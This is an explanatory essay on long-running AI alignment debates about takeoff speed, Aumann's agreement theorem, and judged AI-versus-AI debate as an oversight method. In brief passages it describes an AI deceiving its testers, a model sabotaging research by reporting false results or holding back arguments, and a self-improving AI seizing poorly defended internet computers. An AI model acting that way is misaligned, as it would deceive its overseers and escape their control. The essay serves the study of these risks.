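# Long public debates on AI alignment strategy and why they rarely ended in agreement

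## What was being argued about, and what counts as convergence

The public debates on AI alignment strategy are long exchanges, mostly written, about how quickly AI will pass human ability, how hard it will be to make such AI act as people intend, and what to do beforehand. They began in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. Other researchers took up the same questions in 2018 and again in 2021. The participants were well informed and had time to spare, but most ended with views close to those they started with.

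Some AI researchers propose to supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them debate while a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The record of public debates on alignment strategy is useful for judging this proposal. If years of argument among experts settled so little, why would a debate between machines do better? The answer depends partly on what a debate is for, and "they never agreed" can describe several different failures.

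### Alignment, takeoff and foom

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as its makers and users intend. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at the AI company OpenAI, describes it as getting the AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He separates goal alignment (whether the system pursues the task it was given) from value alignment (whether it keeps to sound principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is new). He sees generalisation as the main difficulty, because training covers the situations its designers thought of, and a smarter system keeps encountering others. Good behaviour in current systems is therefore some evidence about future ones, but the debaters disagree about how much.

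Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, to superintelligence, which is far beyond human ability. Much of this argument took place on the discussion site LessWrong, whose entry *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades and a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months.

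Both end points are vague, so several writers measure takeoff by its effects. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year will bring once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra describes a fast view in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within months, then needs months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, machines must first take over the physical work of making AI too, including making chips. This spreads the change over years, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. A reader who takes "slow" to mean "like the last few decades" is thinking of a third position, that there will be no takeoff.

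Foom is a very fast takeoff, in weeks or less, in which one AI project improves itself far past everyone else. The word combines a claim about speed with a claim about locality, the degree to which growth in AI ability is concentrated in one project rather than spread across the economy. Either claim could be true without the other. Thousands of firms could advance rapidly together in a single year while selling to and copying one another, or one project could pull away from the field over a decade. In the exchanges collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson listed conditions that affect locality: information leaks and shared standards keep competitors level, while designs that depend on a few crucial choices let one competitor get far ahead. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, but the two disagreed about how those conditions would apply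 to AI.

### How a belief about takeoff changes the plan

Alignment strategy is the choice of which research to pursue, what to build, and when to stop, with the aim of making advanced AI systems act as intended. That choice depends on beliefs about takeoff. Suppose a training method has a flaw that shows only when a system is capable enough to deceive the people testing it. In a gradual takeoff, the first system to show the flaw is only a little more capable than the one before, so somebody catches the misbehavior and the engineers repair the method before they build the next system. In a foom, within days the first system to show the flaw may be too powerful for anyone to correct, and the engineers will have had no weaker system on which to make the mistake first. Someone who expects foom will therefore want the theory finished before anyone builds such a system, or will want nobody to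 build it.

OpenAI changed its strategy because its view of how AGI would arrive changed. It once expected AGI to arrive at a single discontinuous moment, so it thought the safest course was to treat current systems with far more caution than their power seemed to require. That is why it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from its use. People who held the older view saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who held the newer view saw it as a chance to learn.

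Who needs persuading also depends on how fast one expects AI takeoff to be. According to the 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in a sudden takeoff the first team to get there would control the outcome and would need the technical details ready in advance, while a slow takeoff would give governments and companies time to react and make it more worthwhile to work on steering them.

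Even people who agree about takeoff can disagree about strategy, including when to stop. *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation where Yudkowsky works, objects that progress can follow a trend line exactly and still be neither slow nor safe. OpenAI expects a future world that differs from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. The response argues that being able to predict such an upheaval is no reason to think that trial and error will get anyone through it. Pachocki, who expects AI increasingly to drive its own development, wants alignment work to continue alongside the growth in capability, but also wants developers to coordinate on slowing down where confidence in safety is lacking.

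### The exchanges and the people in them

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. Yudkowsky is a research fellow at MIRI and the best-known advocate of the view that takeoff will be abrupt and alignment very hard. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, became the main defender of gradual takeoff with his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He also co-invented judged debate between AI systems, a proposal that the record of these human debates bears on.

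The 2021 conversations involved more people, and MIRI published them as chat logs that it deliberately left almost unedited. Besides Yudkowsky and Christiano, the participants included Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI; Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind; Nate Soares of MIRI; Carl Shulman, a researcher who had written guest posts in the 2008 debate; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk.

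| Date | Exchange | Main participants | Chief question |
|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2008 | Posts on Overcoming Bias | Hanson, Yudkowsky | Will one AI project outrun the rest of the world? |
| June 2011 | Live debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm | Hanson, Yudkowsky | The same |
| 2013 | Book of the debate, with a summary and a new technical report | Hanson and Yudkowsky | The same |
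| 24 February 2018 | "Takeoff speeds", an essay | Christiano | Will weaker AI transform the world before superintelligence arrives? |
| September to November 2021 | Chat logs from MIRI | Yudkowsky, Soares, Ngo, Christiano, Cotra, Shah and others | How hard is alignment, and how abrupt will takeoff be? |

The debates were less separate than the table's rows make them look. Hanson wrote another post in 2014, according to LessWrong's page on the debate, and the discussion of takeoff in the 2021 logs begins with Yudkowsky answering Christiano's 2018 essay passage by passage.

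### Three things a debate might achieve

Convergence, strictly defined, is movement of the disputants' stated beliefs toward each other. Observing it requires a claim to which both have given a probability or a near equivalent. Christiano offered one about world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He predicted that it would complete a doubling within four years before it first doubled within one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of the opposite, a fast takeoff, at about one in three. In the September 2021 log of their discussion, Yudkowsky said he would happily argue that no such four-year doubling would come first. Their positions were far apart, but closer than the labels "slow" and "fast" suggest.

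In a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a writer who is evidently Christiano says he gave fast takeoff a 30% chance when he wrote his original post and would now give it 40 to 50%. This shift toward Yudkowsky's view counts as convergence only if Yudkowsky did not move away by as much in the meantime, since two people can revise their forecasts in the same direction and remain equally far apart. Crediting the shift to their debate would take further evidence, because people also change their minds when new AI systems come out.

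Disputants can also converge by agreeing on what divides them. They find a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one mind about the main issue, and each accepts the other's account of why they differ. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their 2021 debate searching, with difficulty, for a crux. Christiano had described the fast scenario as economic growth leaping from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that this was not his view, and that he expected roughly normal growth and then, very suddenly, the end of the world. Two people cannot yet say what they disagree about when one does not recognise his own position in the other's description. Vocabulary can cause the same problem. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, thinks "fast" and "slow" takeoff are such unclear concepts that disputants should first compare the framings they reason with. A question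 on which two people would bet at different odds is also not always a crux, since the loser of a bet on a mathematics contest, for example, may keep his view of takeoff.

An onlooker or judge may reach a correct verdict even if the debaters never agree, and courts and elections require only a verdict from the audience. The 2021 exchange moved some readers toward Yudkowsky's view that takeoff would be abrupt. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of Christiano's four-year doubling dropped by about 4% after the debate, to 69%. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median went from 5 to 7. Eight years earlier, a blogger at Econlib, an economics site, had read the Hanson–Yudkowsky book and sided with Hanson, who expected a gradual takeoff, on the condition that superintelligence came at all. Nobody could yet check whether any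 of these verdicts were right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines debate error as the deviation between the outcome of a debate and the true answer to its question. We can't judge that error from a change in the audience's opinion unless we know the true answer.

Any of these can happen without the others. Two people may persuade each other of the same false claim. They may identify their crux perfectly but find that it can't be settled until later events, so neither has reason to change position. A judge may pick the right side even when neither advocate concedes anything. And a disputant may end with the same probability but have learned a good deal about the other side's reasons or the weak points in their own, which a count of changed minds would miss.

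### Debate with a judge

Judged debate aims only at the correct verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a form in which two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge who knows less than either decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. The scheme depends on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

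A system that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through the debate loses, even if Hawaii is the better idea. Irving and colleagues note that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other as they go. Convergence between the debaters is therefore not part of the design, and its absence from the human debates does not by itself count against the machine version. Evidence that judges of such disputes choose badly would count against it.

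The method is appealing because a weak judge may be able to settle a question far too large for it to work through alone. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to some enormous limit. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent picks out a false one. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. Questions about alignment strategy can seldom be reduced in this way. The argument over takeoff, for example, may come down to a judgement about whether AI resembles the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of the human brain, which a judge has no quick way to test.

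Yet developers may soon want help with these questions. According to Pachocki, OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work through the alignment problem with it. The podcast host Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra, says that every major AI company's plan is to use AI to make AI safe. Cotra told him that uncontrollable superintelligence could arrive within a year of AI automating AI research. If AI systems do alignment research at that pace, somebody must judge which of their proposed directions is right, even when no human expert could have come up with the proposal.

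Training by debate is one proposed alignment method. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a model trained this way is safe. Its example is a slightly superhuman model inside an AI company. One copy helps staff choose and design research directions, while another runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection. The model might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results, and training by debate is supposed to prevent this by making it honest. For that to work, the model must not hold back its best arguments during training, the human judges must reward correct answers reliably enough, and the rules must prevent obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet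 make a strong case of this kind, though they expect better techniques to help. They also limit the model to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as which of two training methods generalises better. They leave out questions that involve value judgements, which at least partly excludes a question like "Should we stop?"

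## What theory says about honest people who keep disagreeing

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008, both believed that two rational people should not agree to disagree. The belief comes from a 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If the theorem applied to real disputants, at least one side in each alignment debate would have reason to be embarrassed by the record. Whether it applies depends on whether real disputants meet its assumptions.

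### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved a theorem about Bayesians, people who give every claim a probability and revise it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. A prior is the probability before the evidence, and a posterior is the probability after it. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. By this theorem, if two Bayesians have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and neither has told the other what it was.

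The proof starts with all the states of the world compatible with the two people's common knowledge. The first person's information sorts these states into groups. Her posterior must be the same in every group, say 70%, or it would not be common knowledge, so her average over all the groups is also 70%. The second person's information sorts the same states differently, but by the same reasoning his average over them equals his posterior. Both averages are the probability of the same event in the same set of states under the same prior, so the two posteriors must be equal.

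It isn't enough for the two merely to know each other's posteriors. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, which a die can stand for. Someone rolls a fair four-sided die, and the claim in question is that it landed on 1 or 4. Ann learns whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Each knows what sort of thing the other has learned. The die shows 1, so Ann's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's number before anyone speaks, and still they differ, because Ben can't tell whether Ann knows his. Talking removes the difference:

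| Turn | Speaker | Announces | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say 1/2 for low or high |
| 2 | Ben | 1/3 | The die does not show 4, or he would be certain |
| 3 | Ann | 1/2 | It does not show 3, or she would now say 0 |
| 4 | Ben | 1/2 | They agree |

Ann only repeats herself on her second turn, but that changes Ben's mind. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement after finitely many steps if the two people share a prior and each has finitely many possible pieces of information. They also showed that, for any number of steps, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step and then suddenly agree.

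Two people can reach this kind of agreement without using everything they know. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a coin in private and then estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree immediately and never revise their estimates, although comparing coins would have settled the question. Such cases have probability zero in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's model, because a listener can normally work out what the speaker saw from an exact number. A listener learns much less from a rounded number such as "about 10%".

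### How much conversation it takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found that lack of time mostly doesn't excuse people for failing to agree, though he had expected it to when he began work on the subject. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) considers two people with a common prior who want their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. They need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, or about a thousand if ε and δ are both 0.1, and two bits per message are enough. The number of messages does not depend on how much either person knows.

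Reaching agreement takes more thinking than talking. Aaronson shows that people with limited computing power can imitate the ideal conversation in a number of steps that again does not depend on how much they know. But that number is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With the same values of ε and δ, the exponent is something like a billion. He calls the procedure impractical and expects improvements, but concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. That conclusion seems too hasty for human beings, because they have to do the computing.

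His paper also shows how strange an ideal conversation would sound. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, after hearing this, says 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, because her 90% already takes his 5% into account and is her best guess at what anyone with more information would conclude. He may say 85% or 95%, but she can't predict whether he will land above or below her number, whereas in an ordinary argument anyone could predict that he would stay below it, perhaps moving to 10 or 15% out of politeness.

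Quick agreement doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Aaronson deliberately ignores whether the agreed estimate matches reality, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions it does. In newer work, people tell each other what they would do instead of what they believe, and *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves that they still come close to agreement in few rounds. But the action they settle on may be poor. In a related setting, *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that the action's value falls exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

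### Cowen and Hanson's accusation

Four years before the foom debate, Hanson and his colleague Tyler Cowen drew a harsh conclusion from this theory in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson 2004), in which they thank Yudkowsky for his comments. They begin by loosening Aumann's assumptions one at a time. The two people need common knowledge only that one estimate is at least as high as the other, not of the exact estimates. They don't have to be certain that the other is honest or has heard correctly, since a small doubt permits only a small difference between their estimates. They may even be full of biases, provided each has a rational core that treats the rest of the mind the way a chief executive treats reports from unreliable staff.

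The common prior is the one assumption that is hard to relax. People with different priors can disagree forever, and theorists don't agree on which differences in priors are rational. Cowen and Hanson therefore ask whether disagreements are honest, which they think is easier to answer. They call a disagreement dishonest, even if nobody is lying, when it comes mainly from people breaking the standards of rationality they hold others to.

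Cowen and Hanson suggest that people break the standard by adopting a prior that favours themselves. People tend to assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than those who disagree with them. In one survey they cite, 94% of professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to be among the top ten leaders of their field. We readily criticise this bias in a judge or a boss. Combined with random influences on belief, such as mood or how a topic first came up, it can keep producing lasting disputes.

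Cowen and Hanson also make a rough estimate. Suppose there are two million academics, one in ten thousand is an honest truth-seeker who understands the theory, and each academic has a thousand long conversations. About ten pairs of truth-seekers should then have stopped disagreeing on anything where self-regard matters. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pair, apart from cults and fans, and conclude that nobody has much reason to think he is one of the truth-seekers.

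A later theorem limits what one can infer from a transcript. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, prove that any finite sequence of announced probabilities could be the opening of a rational conversation, so long as nobody contradicts a speaker who claims certainty. Two people may both say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. An expert may keep saying 3/4 while a student keeps answering 1/4, until the student gives in. So no single record of two people holding their ground proves that either is irrational. But the proof builds a set of possible worlds to fit each transcript, and it is very unlikely that most human arguments happen in worlds of that kind. Cowen and Hanson's evidence is a general pattern in which we can nearly always predict that the other person will answer with something closer to what he said before. That pattern supports a charge against disputants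 in general much better than a charge against any two of them.

### Different priors

Aumann himself saw that the common prior was the weak point of his theorem. He took the assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people given exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann remarked that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree strongly.

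The strongest defence of common priors is that people have little reason to favour their own prior if different genes or a different kindergarten teacher would have given them someone else's. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, formalises this argument by giving each person a "pre-prior", a set of beliefs about how people came to have their priors. He proves that Bayesians who agree enough about those origins must have the same priors. To keep a different prior, a person has to believe that the process that produced it was linked to the truth in a way the other person does not accept.

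Aaronson once suspected that any lasting disagreement must involve someone dishonest, irrational or indifferent to truth. He gave up the assumption of a common prior after finding that communication was not the obstacle to agreement. He says that Sunday school partly gives children their prior over religions, rather than having them update a shared one. He argues against Hanson that Alice can calculate what she would believe with Bob's prior without being obliged to believe it. He doesn't think every prior is rational, only that there may be more than one rational prior. Sethi and Yildiz (2009), in *Public Disagreement*, also start from different priors, and in their model disagreement can survive even after people communicate until their beliefs are public.

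The consequences are easiest to see in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. On seeing evidence, a Bayesian multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If two people start with odds A and B and accept the same likelihood ratio L, they end with odds L × A and L × B. The ratio between their odds is still A/B because L cancels, and it stays the same however much evidence they see, as long as they agree on the likelihood ratio each time.

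Percentages behave differently from odds. The table below compares a sceptic who starts at 0.1% with a worried person who starts at 25%, the starting points of two groups in a later organised study of disagreement about AI risk. The worried person's odds are 333 times the sceptic's in every row.

| Combined likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points |
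|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9.1 |

If both people see evidence that is ten times likelier if the claim is true, the sceptic becomes ten times more worried, but the gap between their probabilities triples. The gap is widest, at nearly 90 percentage points, when the evidence favours the claim by about 55 to 1. Evidence ten times likelier if the claim is false would instead take the pair to 0.01% and 3.2%, and an observer would report that they had nearly converged. In each case, both people learned the same thing. Whether the gap in stated probabilities widens or narrows is therefore poor evidence of whether a debate taught anyone anything.

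### Different readings of the same evidence

People who disagree about AI often don't accept the same likelihood ratio either. Suppose AI improves smoothly for five years. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff may think this is three times as likely under his own view as under the rival one. Someone who expects foom may answer that his view also predicts smooth progress until AI can improve itself, so the ratio is close to 1. If both started out giving gradual takeoff a 50% chance, the first now gives it 75% and the second still gives it about 50%. More years of smooth progress would move them further apart.

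Disagreeing about how to weigh evidence is still a difference in priors, because a full prior covers how probable each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis, as well as how probable the hypotheses are. Aaronson notes that a truly common prior would fix how people weigh evidence. Two people who both start at 50% on foom may therefore seem to share a prior when they share only one number from it. If they disagree about a likelihood ratio, they can at least work on it by asking what each theory predicts, preferably before the evidence comes in.

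### Reasons that resist words, and doubts about the other person

During the debate, Yudkowsky listed likely causes of lasting disagreement, and Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint the list. Several of the causes are hard to communicate: intuitions that come from particular mental pictures, patterns learned from experience, and the habits of a profession. In Aumann's model, this difficulty wouldn't matter. Ann needs only Ben's number, because she knows what number he would have given in every possible state and can work backwards from it.

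Real people can't work backwards so easily. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with no idea of a coin's bias, and each privately tosses it a few times. One then puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, the other at 1/3. The first may have seen one head in one toss or three heads in four, and the second one tail in one toss or one head in four. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may favour his own estimate. Under the theorem they still agree eventually, but only because they share a prior over how many tosses the other was likely to get. People arguing about takeoff have no agreed measure of how much evidence lies behind an intuition. To use Yudkowsky's confidence as evidence, Hanson would need some idea of how likely Yudkowsky would be to feel just as confident if foom were impossible.

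Aumann thought much real disagreement might arise because people who respect each other's ability still suspect each other of systematic bias. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) proves a similar result for people who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. Given some simple consistency conditions, they can agree to disagree about a fact only if they also agree to disagree about their average error. Private information about the world has no bearing on average error, so exchanging more of it would not remove the disagreement.

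Philosophers have a related dispute about epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about a question. Conciliationists hold that when a peer disagrees with you, you should move your view considerably towards theirs, since before the dispute you had no reason to think you were more likely to be right. Defenders of steadfastness reply that someone who reasoned correctly from the evidence may keep their view, and that the disagreement itself can be a sign that the other person is less of a peer than they seemed. But someone who reasoned badly will find this reply just as convincing. Cowen and Hanson point out a practical difficulty with conciliation, which is that when many people disagree, there are many ways to define the middle, and people can disagree about those too.

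Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, doubt that Aumann's result helps much in practice, because identical priors are a problematic assumption and it is hard to make honest estimates common knowledge. They observe that people can fail to reach consensus even after thorough briefing and joint deliberation. They focus on how people should act while they still disagree. If any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member decides for all. In their model, with four well-meaning people whose errors are independent, the chance that somebody takes a moderately harmful step is already about even. They propose that each person become more reluctant to act alone, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind about the facts.

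### Hanson and Yudkowsky on their own disagreement

On 8 December 2008, when the two had been arguing for almost four weeks, Yudkowsky posted "True Sources of Disagreement", chapter 47 of the later book. He had always expected the hard part to be exposing why each side believed what it did. He thought each of them would have to do this for himself, because it is so hard to see how someone else thinks.

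Yudkowsky offered a guess anyway. He said Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes", agents much like humans but cheaper and more numerous, while his own work was about opening the box and redesigning what was inside. Hanson had objected that Yudkowsky's abstractions were unvetted. Yudkowsky compared one of his own growth models with one of Hanson's, judged that experience constrained his at least as well, and wondered whether this was Hanson's real objection. Hanson answered that few readers of the blog could tell which model was better vetted, but thousands of specialists in economic growth could, and that he had also given more detailed reasons. Yudkowsky would not defer to the specialists, because all their experience was of humans. They discussed asking an economist to comment, and Yudkowsky asked whether the one Hanson suggested had already heard Hanson's views on the issue.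 The argument about AI had become an argument about whose training was the better guide, much as Hanson's result on average error would lead one to expect.

Two days later, Yudkowsky worked through the effect of distrust in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", chapter 52. Suppose you tell someone that a fair coin landed heads with 80% probability, which implies evidence of 4 to 1. He replies that he now puts it at 25%, or 1 to 3. If he took your evidence at full strength, his own must be 1 to 12, and you should accept his figure. But if he thinks you overrate yourself and counted your evidence as only 2 to 1, his own is just 1 to 6. If you are sure he was wrong to discount your evidence, you combine your 4 to 1 with his 1 to 6 and arrive at 40%. (The chapter prints 57%, an arithmetic error.) He stays at 25%, and you now disagree only about how far to trust your judgement.

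Yudkowsky thought this was where would-be rationalists get stuck. In theory they could settle the question of trust like any other, but in practice the argument "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". He saw three reasons someone might give for holding out: the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, the other person clearly hasn't taken my arguments into account, or the other person is clearly biased about how far to trust himself. He added that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson commented that these excuses tend to undermine themselves. If you knew that your opponent would hold out only when you were clearly at fault in one of these ways, his holding out would be evidence that you were, and you should back down. Yudkowsky had already written that he felt burned by the conversation and doubted they would finish it.

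## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008 to 2013

Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled their long argument, but they started fairly close together. In a post of 18 November 2008, reprinted as chapter 6 of their book, Hanson listed what they already agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed modestly about the route. Hanson expected engineers to copy human brains into software first, producing emulations, or "ems", while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write a mind directly. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

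Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected very fast growth at some point. Hanson argued that growth had sped up abruptly a few times in the past, most recently with the arrivals of humans, farming and industry, and inferred that another speedup was likely within about a century. The transition would take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. At one doubling a month, an economy grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson was the gradualist of the pair only because he expected most of the world to speed up together, whereas Yudkowsky expected "foom", in which a single AI rapidly improves itself and outpaces everyone else.

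### How they argued

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky took turns posting on the blog they then shared and answered each other in the comments. Shulman and the economist James Miller wrote guest posts. The debate had no moderator, agreed motion or length limit, so Hanson and Yudkowsky could each make their points in any order. Yudkowsky began with the first self-copying molecules and worked forward, hoping to catch any disagreement about premises on the way. Hanson wanted to hear the main claim first and then examine only the premises that mattered to it. When Yudkowsky had still not stated his central argument, Hanson wrote it out for him so that he could answer it. Yudkowsky replied with a different version and apologised for being rushed. He later tried to summarise Hanson's view of how AI would develop, and warned that he might be attacking a straw man. He did not post a plain list of his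 own positions until 11 December, the day after Hanson gave his verdict on the whole case.

The live debate at Jane Street Capital in June 2011 was more structured. It lasted 90 minutes, and the audience voted on a motion before and after. The 2013 book of the debate runs to about 730 pages and includes Kaj Sotala's summary and Yudkowsky's restatement of his case. In a review that October, *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2013) credits both men with being eager to understand each other and to find the source of their disagreement. He leans towards Yudkowsky but says he does not know who is right.

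### Yudkowsky's argument: gains that feed further gains

Yudkowsky treats intelligence as the power to search a huge number of possible designs or plans and find the rare good ones. On his account, whatever does the searching has hardly changed for long stretches of history. Natural selection built brains over hundreds of millions of years, but the brains did not improve natural selection, and progress was steady or accelerated slightly. Human brains then built science and technology, which made people more productive without redesigning the brain, and technology progressed roughly exponentially. An AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would break this pattern, because its discoveries would make it better at discovering.

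He compared this to owning a bond. Someone who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so the total grows in a straight line, y = m·t. Someone who reinvests the interest earns more each year, because growth depends on the total so far. The equation becomes dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially.

On 5 December 2008 Yudkowsky applied the same step to a process that was already exponential. Under Moore's law, computing power had doubled about every eighteen months, so in suitable units computer speed after a time t is e^t. Now suppose that the chip designers are themselves software running on the latest chips. Let t be the time on an ordinary clock and y the time the designers have experienced. The speed of the chips depends on how much thinking has gone into them, so it is e^y. The designers' time passes at this same rate relative to the clock, so dy/dt = e^y.

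To solve this, divide both sides by e^y and integrate. The result is e^(−y) = C − t, where the constant C depends on the starting point, and so y = −ln(C − t). As the clock approaches C, the number inside the logarithm approaches zero and y grows without limit. An ordinary exponential never reaches infinity, since each doubling takes as long as the one before. Here each doubling takes the designers eighteen months of their own time, but they live through those months twice as fast as the last lot:

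| Doubling | Months for the designers | Months on the clock | Total months on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 3rd | 18 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 4th | 18 | 2.25 | 33.75 |
| 10th | 18 | 0.04 | 35.96 |

Infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. (The table lets the speed jump only at the end of each doubling. If it rises continuously, as in the equation, the limit comes after about 26 months.)

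Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He said that physics limits computation and that the model covers only faster minds, whereas the interesting part of the problem was smarter ones. He used the scenario to distinguish strong feedback from weak. He guessed that if engineers at the chip maker Intel had been given computers from ten years in the future, chips would have improved only slightly faster, because computing power was not what held the engineers up. If the engineers had themselves been running on chips six doublings ahead, progress in calendar time would have been 64 times faster. Hanson questioned the guess about Intel, pointing to a chip expert, Jed Harris, who seemed to think that designers did depend on the latest chips.

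Feedback alone does not produce foom. A compiler, a program that turns source code into efficient machine code, can be run on itself, but it gets faster only once. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules, used them to improve a few more, and stalled. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron releases 0.9994 new ones on average but grows if it releases 1.0006. He concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or foom, because improving at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

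He had a biological reason for doubting that returns would diminish soon. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, has much the same layout, and took a few million more years of evolution, yet people can do far more. At least up to the human level, better brains had not become drastically harder to evolve. He also thought that any one of several independent routes would be enough for a sudden jump. An AI that was improving slowly might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or it might learn enough AI theory to redesign itself properly.

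Besides arguing for a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky argued that a single project would pull ahead. He pointed to the AI programs of his day, whose designs differed so much that nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new system, so each program did its own learning. An AI would find it far easier to change its own code than to sell the change to an AI built differently. The improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would therefore stay with the project that made them. He thought that AIs sophisticated enough to overcome this barrier would already understand AI theory, and that the takeoff should have begun by then.

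### Hanson's argument: many small pieces that leak

Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keeping the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe this plan. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They had the right idea and a long head start, but they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved them. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

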